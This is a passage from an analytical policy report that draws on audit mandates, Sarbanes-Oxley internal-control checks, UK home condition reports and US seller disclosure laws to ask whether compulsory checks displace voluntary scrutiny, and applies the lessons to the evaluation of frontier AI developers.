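The clearest change was in the length of auditors' statements, which typically ran to about 115 words before 1934 and about 200 afterwards. After allowing for trends and for differences between companies, Bourveau and colleagues put the growth at about 50%, although their estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 64%. The longer statements probably did not reflect much extra work. Auditors took at most slightly longer to sign off the accounts, and the number of certified accountants per company did not rise beyond its existing trend.

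Auditors also began to refer less often to a company's financial condition and more often to accounting principles. Before 1934, 43% of their statements referred to the company's financial position or condition, and 3% mentioned accounting principles. Afterwards the figures were 26% and 38%. For example, the American I. G. Chemical Corporation's auditor gave an opinion on its financial condition in 1932, but in 1935 the same auditor gave an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles.

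Auditors vouch for less in the newer opinion. A company can follow every accounting rule and still be close to failure. But in many of the older statements, auditors had vouched for more than they had checked, and a reader who took those statements at face value was worse informed than one who understood the narrower wording. Uniform statements are also easier to compare, because an unusual sentence stands out when almost all of them read alike.

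Bourveau and colleagues do not blame the mandate for this change, mainly because the change began before it. The Federal Reserve Board had proposed a standard statement in 1917, and the accountants' institute proposed another in 1929. In January 1934, months before Congress passed the 1934 act, the institute and the New York Stock Exchange agreed on a new version, after correspondence that had begun before the 1933 act. Auditors did not have to use this version, but it came into general use.

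Auditors also had a legal reason to promise less. In the early 1930s a New York court ruled in a case about an auditor who had approved a fraudulent company's accounts. The ruling, *Ultramares v. Touche*, meant that people other than the client could sue an auditor for gross negligence as well as fraud. In February 1933 nine of the largest audit firms wrote to the stock exchange to argue for less extensive checking than the exchange was considering.

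This timing makes it unlikely that the mandate started the change, but it may have sped it up. Auditors could see legislation coming, and the 1933 act increased their liability again. Bourveau and colleagues accept that the SEC may have been a catalyst.

Their other evidence is that companies traded over the counter, which the mandate did not cover, went through much the same change. But this comparison is limited because the same audit firms could serve both kinds of company, and a firm that adopted new wording for one client had little reason to keep the old wording for another. The over-the-counter group was also small. In the most demanding estimate, references to accounting principles rose by 23 points overall, and by 3.5 points more among companies under the mandate than among the others. The margin of error on that 3.5-point difference is about 18 points either way, which is too imprecise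 to rule out that the mandate caused most of the rise.

### What the market data could detect

Bourveau and colleagues also tested whether investors valued the compulsory audits. They compared companies first audited after the mandate with companies that had already chosen an audit, measuring market value and how easily investors could trade the shares. If investors had valued the new audits, the first group should have gained relative to the second. It should also have gained if the mandate had destroyed a useful signal, because investors could no longer mark a company down for lacking an audit. They found no significant relative gain in either measure.

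However, only a large effect would have been detectable. The best estimate is that the newly audited companies lost about 7% of their market value relative to the others, but the margin of error runs from a 28% loss to a 20% gain, which could easily include a moderate loss of signalling value.

The comparison would also miss any benefit that all companies shared. If compulsory audits made investors trust the stock exchanges more, shares in both groups would have risen together. Bourveau and colleagues looked for such a benefit by comparing the exchanges with the over-the-counter market. Days without trades became less common for shares on the exchanges, relative to over-the-counter shares, but the difference disappeared when larger companies were given more weight. They think a large market-wide benefit is unlikely because the mandate forced so few companies to change. That is reasonable,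 although audited companies' portion of total market value rose by about ten percentage points after 1934, which suggests that some of the newly audited companies were large.

### The auditor's check of internal controls

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its internal controls each year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test the controls and report any material weakness, meaning a fault that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

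Many companies are exempt from the auditor's check. Exemption depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, companies with a float of at least $75 million have needed the check since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for smaller companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Since 2012, newly listed companies have been able to skip it for up to five years if their revenue stays below a limit ($1.235 billion in 2025). In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million, such as biotechnology firms with no products on the market yet. Exempt companies must still have their accounts audited, and their managers must still assess the controls.

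Some exempt companies buy the check anyway. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) counted them and recorded how many companies later issued restatements, which are corrections to published accounts.

| Year | Exempt companies | Companies that bought the check | Share | Restatement rate with the check | Restatement rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2006 | 5,858 | 103 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
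| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

The law probably contributed even to the 2009 peak. Small companies still expected the requirement to apply to them, and GAO thinks some started early. The number fell after Congress made the exemption permanent. The 2025 review reports that some companies about to lose their exemption similarly pay their auditor to examine their controls in advance. An expected requirement can therefore lead companies to start some checks early, while they are still technically voluntary.

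At most 7% of exempt companies bought the check, so extending the mandate to them could have displaced little voluntary effort. In 1933, by contrast, four-fifths of public companies already had an audit. The 7% figure covers only small companies. Large companies must buy the check, so nobody can observe how many would choose to.

### Whether anyone notices a voluntary check

Companies that paid an auditor to check their controls had fewer restatements in every year except 2011. This may be because the check works, or because companies with good controls are more willing to have them tested. If the second explanation is right, buying the check is a useful signal of good controls, provided investors know about it. In 2013 GAO recommended that the SEC consider making companies state clearly whether they had the check. The SEC replied that investors could work this out from available information.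 In 2020 the SEC added a box to the cover of the annual report to show whether the report includes the auditor's opinion on controls.

It is less clear that investors reward companies for choosing the check. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO for its 2025 review that a voluntary check would increase their confidence in a company's accounts, and a third said it might not affect the rating. GAO had earlier surveyed companies that had the check, and only a quarter answered. About 80% of respondents thought the check had improved their controls, but no more than 30% saw benefits such as easier access to capital. These replies suggest that many companies value the check for what they learn from it. Such a company would have reason to keep a thorough check whether or not the law required a weaker one.

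### Missed weaknesses and costs

A favourable opinion from the auditor does not guarantee that the controls work. Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella (2023), whose study GAO summarises, examined 53 companies that had to restate their accounts and 53 that did not. Auditors had warned of weak controls in advance at only 34% of the companies that restated, compared with about 6% of the others, so a warning was informative, but its absence was not very reassuring. An earlier study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 28% of them.

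Weaknesses in controls also go unnoticed or unrepaired when no auditor checks them. Among companies whose managers had declared their controls effective, those without an auditor's opinion had a restatement rate 46% higher than those with one, according to a 2009 analysis by the data firm Audit Analytics. Managers of small companies do often admit to problems. From 2014 to 2018, 40% of companies in the SEC's smallest category called their own controls ineffective, compared with 9% and 4% in the two larger categories, according to SEC figures reported in Governance Intelligence's *CII criticizes dropping smaller company ICFR auditor attestations*. But research by Ge, Koester and McVay suggests that exempt companies may take longer to fix such problems, according to a summary by the accounting firm Schneider Downs.

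Size and age complicate all these comparisons, since small and young companies have fewer accountants and more errors whatever the law requires. From 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of exempt companies that weren't newly listed made significant restatements each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies with the check and 4% of newly listed companies, according to SEC figures in GAO's review. Restatement rates also include only errors that someone has found, and an auditor who tests the controls is more likely to find them.

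The cost is easier to observe. GAO tracked the audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median fee rose by $80,000 in the year before the change, $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change, and $47,000 in the year after. Some of this increase reflects the companies' growth, but after adjusting for revenue, GAO still found fees 19% higher under the requirement. These fees don't include managers' time. One biotechnology company expected its audit fee to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000.

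A required check can also take up more of an auditor's time without any change in the law. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the increase on demands from the body that inspects auditors. Others complained that inspectors raised more minor issues and wanted more documentation. Officials at the inspection body replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. If the complaint is right, paperwork may be displacing harder work, but one company's hours are weak evidence of that.

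### Staying below the threshold

A company near the threshold has a reason to stay small, or to keep its public float low by leaving more of its shares with insiders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used the bunching of companies around such thresholds to estimate the cost of regulation. A 2014 study that GAO cites found that the cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley led some private companies to sell themselves to a public company instead of listing their own shares. Still, GAO identified 539 companies that came under the requirement for the first time between 2020 and 2022 and had not bought the check before.

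In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold sharply (*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of public reporting would need the auditor's check (Venable, *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform*, 2026). The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

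Under the SEC's proposal, companies with about 93.5% of total public float would still be subject to the full rules, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. But about 60% of the companies that now need the check would become exempt, by an SEC estimate cited in the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. The center opposes the exemptions, and it represents the audit profession, which earns fees from the check. George Georgiev (2026), a law professor with no such stake, also objects. He argues that Congress meant the exemption for new companies as a temporary concession, and that the proposal would make going without the check the norm for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed.

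The debate is partly about who pays and who benefits. The governance scholar Lawrence Cunningham (2025), who favours looser thresholds, told a congressional committee that active investors often find Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures redundant. Passive investors rely on them as a safeguard for the whole market, but each company bears its own share of the cost, and this mismatch is the usual argument for making a check compulsory.

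If the SEC adopts the rule, it will create a test much like the British exemption of 2004. Companies that have had the check for up to two decades will be able to drop it, and the box on the annual report will show which ones do. The five-year wait would apply regardless of size, so a frontier developer that listed its shares under the new rule could be exempt from the check even if it were among the most valuable companies in the country.

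### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The main argument for exempting small companies, that a fixed cost weighs heavily on them, is weak for frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars on computing power. Like the listed companies of 1933, these developers already accept some outside scrutiny, so a mandate is more likely to change the depth and content of their evaluations than to introduce evaluations. The closest precedent is therefore the change in audit statements. Companies kept their audits, but auditors worried about lawsuits moved towards a question they could answer more safely. An AI evaluator with similar worries might report that a developer had followed its own procedures rather than judge whether its model was dangerous.

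AI evaluation, however, lacks the market that helped keep early auditors independent. Price Waterhouse audited 106 of the sampled companies in 1933 and could survive the loss of any one of them. An evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Reputation, which Bourveau and colleagues credit with disciplining auditors, would do much less to protect such an evaluator's independence.

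Auditing was also fairly mature by the time Congress acted. The leading American textbook was in its fourth edition, and the SEC could at first leave the methods to the profession. Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparably settled methods, and the deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are not yet feasible. A law that left the methods to AI evaluators could require very little, and one that prescribed today's tests could keep them in use after better ones appeared.

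In the 1930s sample, companies that chose an audit tended to have a greater need for investors' money. Investors who distrusted a company's accounts could pay less for its shares or buy others. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible may be neither a customer nor a shareholder of the developer, and so have no such way to reward it for a careful evaluation. The high rate of voluntary audits before 1934 is therefore weak evidence that developers would pay for the evaluations that matter most to the public.

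## House condition reports in England and Scotland

House buyers can commission a check before paying, and they bear most of the loss if a serious fault goes unnoticed. People who rely on company accounts or are affected by an AI model can seldom commission their own check. The UK and Scottish governments nevertheless decided that house sellers should supply a report on the building's condition. The UK government dropped the requirement for England and Wales before it took effect, but Scotland has required a report since December 2008.

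English buyers in the 2000s could choose between three products. Lenders use a mortgage valuation to check whether the house is worth the loan, and it contains little about the house's condition. A Home Buyer's Survey reports on condition. A building survey, which most people call a full structural survey, goes into more detail and is more common for older or larger houses.

### A compulsory report becomes voluntary

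The Housing Act 2004 let ministers require a Home Information Pack from anyone putting a home on the market in England and Wales. According to Hansard's *Home Information Pack Regulations* (2006), the government laid the detailed rules before Parliament in June 2006 and planned to start a year later. The pack was to include a Home Condition Report written by a certified inspector, and the government expected sellers, buyers and lenders to rely on it.

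The main aim was to stop sales collapsing after both sides had spent money on them. *The role of condition information in the home buying and selling process* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2010) estimated that failed sales cost consumers about £327 million a year. Surveys or valuations that revealed a problem accounted for 43% of the failures, or about £140 million.

On 18 July 2006, five weeks after the rules reached Parliament, the housing minister Yvette Cooper made the condition report voluntary. Cooper feared that the 7,000 inspectors needed would not be ready in time, according to Housebuilder's *Home information packs* (2006), but kept compulsory reports "on the table" in case the voluntary ones failed. Catherine Baksi reported in the *Law Gazette* that many lenders would also have been unable to rely on the reports until 2008 or 2009. The Law Society, which represents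 solicitors, had opposed compulsory reports, arguing that buyers could not rely on a survey the seller had commissioned and paid for.

Ministers expected sellers to include the condition report anyway. In *Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments Twenty-Fourth Report*, the junior minister Baroness Andrews predicted in June 2007 that consumers would recognise the value of condition reports. The packs became compulsory that August for homes with four or more bedrooms, in September for those with three, and in December for the rest. They had to contain proof of ownership, an energy rating and the results of standard searches on matters such as local planning and drainage. That December, in *Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments Fifth Report*, Andrews acknowledged "a slow uptake" of condition reports.

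Hardly any English sellers supplied a report, although the older disclosure result implies that all but the owners of the worst houses should have done so. Conveyancers (the lawyers who handle house sales) and mortgage lenders told the Department for Communities and Local Government's researchers that a report could lower the price by worrying buyers at the first viewing, even if the faults were minor. They thought that only a compulsory scheme would let buyers compare houses fairly. Sellers of sound houses also had little to gain if buyers distrusted any report a seller had paid for. And because reports were so rare, buyers could infer almost nothing about a particular house from the lack of one.

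### Searches that lawyers repeated

Even the compulsory documents often did not replace the buyer's own checks. Michael Garson told the House of Lords committee that in most cases the buyer still needed a second search. Under English law the buyer bears the risk of undiscovered problems, so the buyer's lawyer had to guard against incomplete or outdated searches. The search companies' trade body replied that buyers and lenders could rely on the searches in the pack and did not need to repeat them.

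The Carsberg Review of 2008, sponsored by organisations of surveyors and estate agents, found that a substantial number of conveyancers still commissioned their own searches rather than rely on those in the Home Information Packs, according to the Birmingham Post. Few buyers showed any interest in the packs, which cost sellers around £350. The review called them the "worst of all worlds" and recommended making them voluntary. Five solicitors interviewed in 2009 by consultants for the Department for Communities and Local Government also did their own searches, because they feared that the packs might not keep up with changes in the law.

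A required check does not crowd out a voluntary one if nobody relies on the required check. The buyer's lawyer still ordered a search, as before, so the buyer and seller together paid for the same search twice.

In May 2010 a new government suspended the packs within days of taking office. The housing minister Grant Shapps later said research into buyers' distrust supported the decision, according to the UK Government's *Lack of trust condemned HIPs to failure*. But that research was about information on a building's condition, which the packs did not have to include, so it is better evidence of how buyers might have received a compulsory condition report than of what they thought of the searches.

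### What English buyers bought and whom they trusted

The research that Shapps cited included a June 2009 Ipsos MORI online survey of 2,000 recent or prospective buyers and sellers. Of these, 96% thought information about a home's condition was important, and 87% wanted it as early as possible. Far fewer seem to have paid for it, since the consultancy DTZ estimated that 20 to 40% of buyers commissioned a Home Buyer's Survey or a specialist investigation, such as one for damp.

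That range is a judgement rather than a count. Surveys of consumers had produced figures of 40 to 54%, while people in the surveying industry suggested 15 to 20%. DTZ discounted the consumer figures because many buyers mistook a mortgage valuation for a survey. That seems to have been right, because 54% of buyers in Ipsos MORI's results said they had paid for a full building survey, more than three times the share in earlier government trials. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) put the true figure at around 20%, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Condition information in the home buying and selling process* (2010).

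Even at the top of DTZ's range, only 40% of buyers commissioned a survey, and the rest relied on a valuation and their own impressions. A compulsory report could therefore have displaced a survey for at most 40% of buyers, and would have given the others their first professional account of the building's condition. That left much less room for crowding out than there was among American public companies in 1933, four-fifths of which already had audits.

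Buyers' trust was a bigger obstacle. In the Ipsos MORI survey, 64% agreed that the seller should be responsible for supplying information about condition, but only 16% would trust it if it came from the seller, and 78% said they would trust only an independent surveyor they had appointed. These figures may overstate the resistance to a professional report, because respondents could have taken information that "came from the seller" to mean the seller's own word. When the government tried out Home Condition Reports in 2004, 88% of the buyers who received one thought it accurate and 95% found it useful.

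Buyers may find a seller's report useful and still want their own survey. In a pilot of sellers' packs in Bristol, 36% doubted the reliability of a report commissioned by the seller, and some conveyancers advised buyers to get an independent survey. Later government trials, which encouraged sellers to include the voluntary report, found that 38% of buyers commissioned a Home Buyer's Survey and 16% a full structural survey. DTZ concluded that the seller's report had not replaced buyers' surveys. This is plausible, but buyers' confusion about what they had bought probably inflated both figures, and DTZ did not estimate how many would have commissioned a survey without a seller's report.

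### Scotland's Home Report

The day after Cooper's announcement, the Scottish Executive confirmed that it would go ahead with its own scheme, according to *Sellers surveys dropped in England* in Scots Law News. Most Scottish sellers now have to provide a Home Report before marketing a home. It consists of an energy report, a seller's questionnaire, and a "single survey" by a surveyor. The single survey includes a valuation and grades needed repairs, with category 3 for urgent ones.

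In *The Scottish Home Report*, the law professor Stewart Brymer describes three problems the scheme was meant to solve. Most buyers relied on a mortgage valuation alone. Sellers advertised homes at "offers over" an artificially low price to attract bidders. Rival bidders each had to pay for a survey or valuation of the same home, and those who lost got no refund.

The main evidence on how the scheme has worked is the Scottish Government's *Research to Inform the Five Year Review of the Home Report*, carried out in 2014. Researchers interviewed people in the industry and sent a questionnaire to recent buyers and sellers. Only 928 people (10%) replied, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide.

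The review found that rival bidders no longer commissioned separate surveys. Many professionals said, however, that bidders had already avoided this duplication by making offers "subject to survey", so that only the successful bidder paid for one. Others replied that not everyone had used such offers and that a bad survey could still put the agreed price in doubt. The decline in duplicate surveys was therefore not entirely due to the Home Report.

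In addition to the required report, 23% of buyers had another survey or valuation, mostly for the lender's benefit. Of these additional checks, 58% were mortgage valuations and 61% followed the lender's advice. Lenders typically rejected a Home Report valuation that was more than 12 weeks old, differed too much from the agreed price, or came from a surveyor who was not on their approved list. Only about a fifth of the additional surveys, or about 5% of all buyers, involved a closer look at something such as damp or a roof that the first surveyor could not reach.

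### Removed duplication or displaced scrutiny

If buyers learn as much from the shared report as they would have from their own surveys, a fall in the number of surveys means the rule has removed duplication. It has displaced scrutiny only if buyers end up knowing less about the house.

Suppose a house has dry rot that a competent surveyor would miss 30% of the time. Five people bid for the house, and each commissions a separate survey. Those who learn of the rot bid less, so the winner will probably be someone whose surveyor missed it. If the surveyors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the rot is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The table compares this with other arrangements.

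| Arrangement | Surveys paid for | Chance that the winner does not know about the rot |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five bidders commissions a survey | 5 | 83% |
| Only the winning bidder commissions one | 1 | 30% |
| The seller supplies a report by an equally careful surveyor | 1 | 30% |
| The seller supplies a report by a surveyor who misses or plays down the rot half the time | 1 | 50% |

Five private surveys protect the winning bidder less well than one, because the bidders do not share what they learn. Even a rather lenient shared report protects the winner better than five private ones, but less well than a single careful survey by the winner, which buyers could already get by making offers subject to survey. In practice, all five surveyors may miss a fault beneath the floorboards, which would lower the chance that at least one of them finds it from 83% towards 30%.

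Whether Scottish buyers lost any scrutiny also depends on how thorough their own checks had been. Most had relied on mortgage valuations. Surveyors told the Scottish Government's researchers that they inspected homes as thoroughly for the Home Report as for the fuller survey buyers could previously commission. For most buyers, the required survey was therefore more thorough than the check it replaced. Those most likely to have lost scrutiny are the minority who would have chosen a full structural survey and now rely on the Home Report instead. The review did not estimate how many buyers commissioned such surveys before 2008, so the size of this group is unknown.

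Buyers' opinions of the report had worsened by year five. The share who found it helpful fell from 81% in an earlier interim review to 74%, and the share who considered the single survey reliable fell from 74% to 63%. Buyers mainly complained that surveyors had missed faults. A visual inspection could not have revealed many of these, since the surveyor does not move furniture, test the heating or look under the floor. The falling ratings may therefore reflect the limits of the inspection, which buyers often misunderstood, rather than careless work.

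90% of first-time buyers found the report helpful, but only 67% of other buyers did. Some of the more experienced buyers would have remembered surveys they had commissioned themselves, and may have noticed that the report was less thorough. They may also have been harder to impress. A quarter of all buyers thought the report contained too little information, and 61% would have liked to speak to the surveyor, which is easier for buyers who hire the surveyor themselves.

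A report improves a house only if someone makes the repairs it identifies. Among buyers whose report identified repairs, 75% made at least one. Only 36% of sellers did so before selling, and half of those sellers spent £250 or less.

### The surveyor's duty to the buyer

A buyer who relies on someone else's surveyor needs a remedy if the report is wrong. In Scotland the surveyor has a legal duty to take reasonable care towards the eventual buyer as well as the seller, so a buyer who loses money because of a careless report can claim damages. According to Brymer, this duty to the buyer was the main point of negotiation with surveyors when the scheme was designed. It helps a shared report replace several private ones, because buyers don't have to commission a second survey just to have someone to hold responsible.

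The same liability has made the reports less informative. People in the industry told the Scottish Government's researchers that surveyors protected themselves with "neutral, bland" language and so many caveats that their comments risked losing any meaning. Some surveyors said they had inspected a home thoroughly but felt unable to give their full opinion of it. American auditors responded similarly to the threat of lawsuits in the 1930s. The reports are also long, usually at least 40 pages, and begin with five or six pages of terms and conditions.

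Liability does not remove the seller's influence. Most sellers (84%) commissioned the report through their selling agent, who may send a surveyor a lot of work. Agents considered it normal to ask a surveyor to reconsider a repair grade. One said that surveyors would not lie about dry rot but were "malleable on the categories". Some sellers had also held "beauty parades", hiring several surveyors and using the most flattering report, although agents and surveyors thought this had become less common. A buyer can sue over a fault that the surveyor carelessly missed, but would find it much harder to prove a loss from a grade of 2 that should have been a 3.

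Lenders disliked lending on a valuation that the seller had commissioned, so they accepted it only if they had approved the surveyor, although the seller still paid. An individual buyer cannot limit the seller's choice of surveyor in this way.

In 2010, the English working group on condition reports similarly preferred to make the surveyor liable to several parties, provided that insurers would cover the risk.

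### England's second attempt

In June 2026 the UK government again committed to compulsory condition reports. Under its *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026), sellers will have to prepare a "sales pack", including searches and a property condition report, before listing a home. Ministers plan to legislate before the end of the current Parliament and to encourage voluntary packs in the meantime. The requirement should apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland.

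Of the 1,133 responses to a public consultation, 79% had favoured making sellers and agents provide comprehensive information at the start, but only 58% wanted it to include both searches and a condition report. Among surveyors, who would do the extra work, 34% wanted both included. Opponents worried that reports would go out of date, that sellers would have to pay for them, that lenders would not accept them and that buyers would not trust them. All of these problems had arisen with the Home Information Packs or in Scotland.

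The government has settled few of the details that will decide whether buyers rely on the new report. It expects surveyors to be responsible for the information about condition, and wants a report "tailored to the property age and type". Guidance will set out when information needs updating and what would make lenders accept it and buyers trust it. In its roadmap, the government also promises liability rules for shared property data, but it does not commit to letting buyers sue the seller's surveyor, as they can in Scotland. The plans do not mention buyers' own surveys, so presumably buyers will remain free to commission them.

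RICS went to court over the Home Information Packs in 2007, but it welcomed the reforms. It wants only qualified and regulated surveyors to carry out the assessments, and wants the assessments to suit the property. It also asked for help to ensure there are enough surveyors, including in small firms. RICS has an interest here, since its members would gain work and protection from less qualified competitors. But a shortage of inspectors was one reason the compulsory report was dropped in 2006, and an unqualified inspector would give buyers a good reason to pay for a second survey.

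The timing of the contract may affect whether buyers commission their own surveys as much as the quality of the seller's report does. English buyers can currently withdraw without penalty until the two sides exchange contracts, so they have time for a survey after the seller accepts their offer. Once sales packs are well established, the government plans to require contracts that bind both sides earlier, with penalties for withdrawing without a legitimate reason. It has not yet defined those reasons. If they include a serious fault found by the buyer's own surveyor, the buyer will have something like the American right to inspect. If they do not, buyers will have to pay for a survey before they know whether they will get the house, or depend on the seller's report. The reform could then discourage independent surveys even if the seller's report is good.

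## Sellers' disclosure forms and the buyer's right to inspect in the United States

Most American states require a home seller to fill in a form about the home's known defects, and leave the buyer to decide whether to hire an inspector. Unlike Scotland, they generally don't require the seller to commission a survey. Buyers could treat the form as a substitute for an inspection, or it could alert them to faults that an inspector should examine. A few rules also protect the buyer's chance to inspect.

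### Why estate agents wanted disclosure

In 1942 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a claim from a man who had bought a house infested with termites. The seller had known about them but had no legal duty to tell the buyer. Lefcoe (2004), in *Property Condition Disclosure Forms*, describes how most states abandoned that position. In the 1960s, courts began to require sellers to disclose serious hidden defects they knew about, and some courts held estate agents liable for what sellers left out.

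In the 1984 case *Easton v. Strassburger*, a California court held that real estate agents must inspect a home and disclose what a reasonable inspection would reveal. The sellers had not told the buyer about past landslides, and had answered "no" on a form asking whether they knew of any soil problems. After the house sold for $170,000, the ground slipped again. The jury put only 5% of the blame on the sellers' agent, but the agent had to cover the entire judgment because the sellers and the builder could not pay.

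Agents then lobbied for laws putting the main responsibility on sellers. Only California and Maine had such a law in 1991, when the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, began its national campaign. By 2004 about two-thirds of states did. Lefcoe cites a study of insurance claims in five southern states, in which 76% of lawsuits against agents involved the property's condition. A signed form gives an agent proof that the buyer knew about a fault, and someone else to blame if the form is wrong. Agents also found that buyers were less likely to back out over an inspector's findings if the seller had already described the problem.

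The forms are usually four to eight pages long and cover items such as the roof, foundations, plumbing and wiring. With few exceptions, sellers have to report only what they actually know and need not investigate. Shortly before California's law took effect, the Los Angeles Times' *New Home Sales Law Could Trip Up Owners* included a warning that most owners do not know the condition of such technical items. The State of Ohio's *Residential Property Disclosure Form* carries a notice that it is "not a substitute for any inspections" and encourages buyers to get their own.

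### What disclosure did to prices

If buyers cannot tell good houses from bad ones, they offer an average price, and some owners of good houses decide not to sell. Disclosure should therefore raise the average price if buyers believe the forms. Nanda and Ross (2008), in *The Impact of Property Condition Disclosure Laws on Housing Prices*, tested this with data from 291 metropolitan areas for 1984 to 2004, using the different dates on which 34 states adopted disclosure laws.

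They first compared price growth in each area with its usual growth and with the national trend. In the four years after a state adopted a law, prices grew 0.167 percentage points a quarter faster, or about 2.7% in total. They then compared these areas with others that had been about as likely to come under a law, judging by their economy, politics and number of complaints against agents. This method gave an increase of 3.3 to 3.5%.

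A third calculation gave 2.6%, but it added up differences from four years before the law to four years after it, so some of that gain may predate the law. A local housing boom that began around the same time as a law would also inflate all three estimates. The evidence for a modest rise is reasonable but not conclusive.

Disclosure can raise prices on average and still lower them for houses that have something to disclose. In *Do Seller Disclosures Affect Property Values?*, Pope compared homes inside and outside North Carolina's flood zones before and after the state made sellers reveal whether a home was in one. He found that disclosure lowered prices in the zones by 4%. Before then, the prices of comparable homes inside and outside the zones had not differed substantially, according to Virginia Tech (2007). Pope also found that homes near Raleigh-Durham airport, which already sold for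 4% less than others, lost a further 3% after the city required sellers to disclose aircraft noise.

The official flood maps had long been public, so buyers could have checked them without the seller's help, but few seem to have done so. Lee (2025), in *Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information*, cites a survey in which only 14% of buyers in high-risk areas had learned of the flood risk before completing the purchase. Lee also found that after states added a flood question to the seller's form, the yearly chance that a community suffered flood damage fell by 38%, partly because fewer people moved into risky areas. Lee found no such fall in five states that required a form without a flood question. Flood disclosure therefore informed buyers who had mostly not been checking, so it had little voluntary scrutiny to displace.

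*The Effect of Disclosure* examined homes near the borders between states with and without a disclosure law. Homes covered by a law sold sooner and closer to the asking price. The differences were larger where buyers' agents had less experience and where incomes or education were lower, which suggests that disclosure helps most where buyers are least able to investigate.

*When risk does not discount* (2026) found less encouraging evidence in South Carolina. After the state required fuller flood disclosure, prices rose in areas with a history of serious flooding. Appraisers, who estimate a home's value, used less negative language and compared these homes with more properties outside the flood zones. The disclosure law may therefore have been followed by weaker work from the professionals meant to provide an independent view. Because appraisers do not inspect houses for defects, this is only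 indirect evidence about inspections.

### Whether the forms displaced inspections

The direct test of crowding out would compare the number of professional inspections with and without a disclosure law. None of the studies of prices and sales did this, and there appears to be no controlled study of the question.

The available figures suggest that inspections became more common. Lefcoe reports that the share of California buyers who hired an inspector rose from 20% to 60% in the years after the state's law, and that a later national study put the share at 77%. The California figures come from a 1993 newspaper article and have no comparison group. After the landslide case, agents had a strong reason to recommend inspections whether or not the seller filled in a form, which may explain much of the increase.

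The forms may still have helped, because sellers and inspectors know different things. An owner may remember that the basement floods every spring, which an inspector visiting in August could easily miss. An inspector may notice a cracked furnace part that has leaked carbon monoxide for years without the owner knowing. If the form mentions damp in one corner, the inspector can start there.

Some buyers may still skip an inspection because of the information they have already received. Lefcoe worries that buyers trust an agent's own search for defects too much, and cites Ohio research suggesting that this mistake is most common among the lowest-income buyers. The total number of inspections could rise even if these buyers had fewer.

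Relying on the form alone can also leave a buyer without a legal remedy. In a 2004 Kansas case, the sellers lied on their form about a leaking basement. The state's supreme court denied the buyers damages because they had declined the inspection their contract allowed, and an inspection would have exposed the lie.

### Why a seller might prefer not to know

A duty to disclose known defects gives an owner who suspects a problem a reason not to investigate it. In Ohio, regulators expect an agent to tell later buyers about a bad inspection report even if the seller disputes it, according to Ohio Realtors' *Dealing with a Negative Home Inspection Report*. A seller can avoid this disclosure by not commissioning a report, and has some reason to favour a buyer who won't commission one either. After the landslide case, the agents' national association made a similar choice when it removed from its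 code of ethics an obligation to look for faults that a competent investigation would reveal.

Less investigation can be desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, showed that sellers who are allowed to conceal bad news investigate too much, and that a duty to disclose corrects this. An example adapted from Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, illustrates the reasoning.

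Suppose a house is worth $300,000 if the ground beneath it is dry and $200,000 if there is water. The seller and buyer both think the two cases are equally likely. A buyer who knows about the water can drain the ground, which adds $20,000 to the house's value after costs. The average benefit of a survey is therefore $10,000, so a survey that costs $12,000 is not worth having.

If the seller must disclose the result, the house sells for either $300,000 or $220,000 after a survey, an average of $260,000. Without a survey, it sells for $250,000. A survey would raise the average price by $10,000 but cost $12,000, so the seller is right not to get one.

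Suppose the seller may hide a bad result. A good result still brings $300,000, and after a bad one the seller can stay silent and hope for the $250,000 that buyers pay for an unsurveyed house. The average is $275,000, so the survey looks profitable. Once all sellers reason this way, buyers take silence to mean water and pay only $220,000. Sellers then do better with a survey than without one, but after paying for it they average $248,000, which is $2,000 less than if nobody had commissioned one. The duty to disclose reduces voluntary investigation here, but it removes only surveys that cost more than they were worth.

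This conclusion depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same knowledge. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that someone who has lived in a house for ten years often has suspicions about it that a buyer cannot have. Suppose most sellers still have an even chance of water, so buyers pay about $250,000 for a house with no survey, but a few sellers have good reason to be more confident or more worried. All sellers must disclose what a survey finds.

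| Seller | Chance of water | Average price after a survey | Change in price from surveying | Average benefit from draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10% | $292,000 | +$42,000 | $2,000 |
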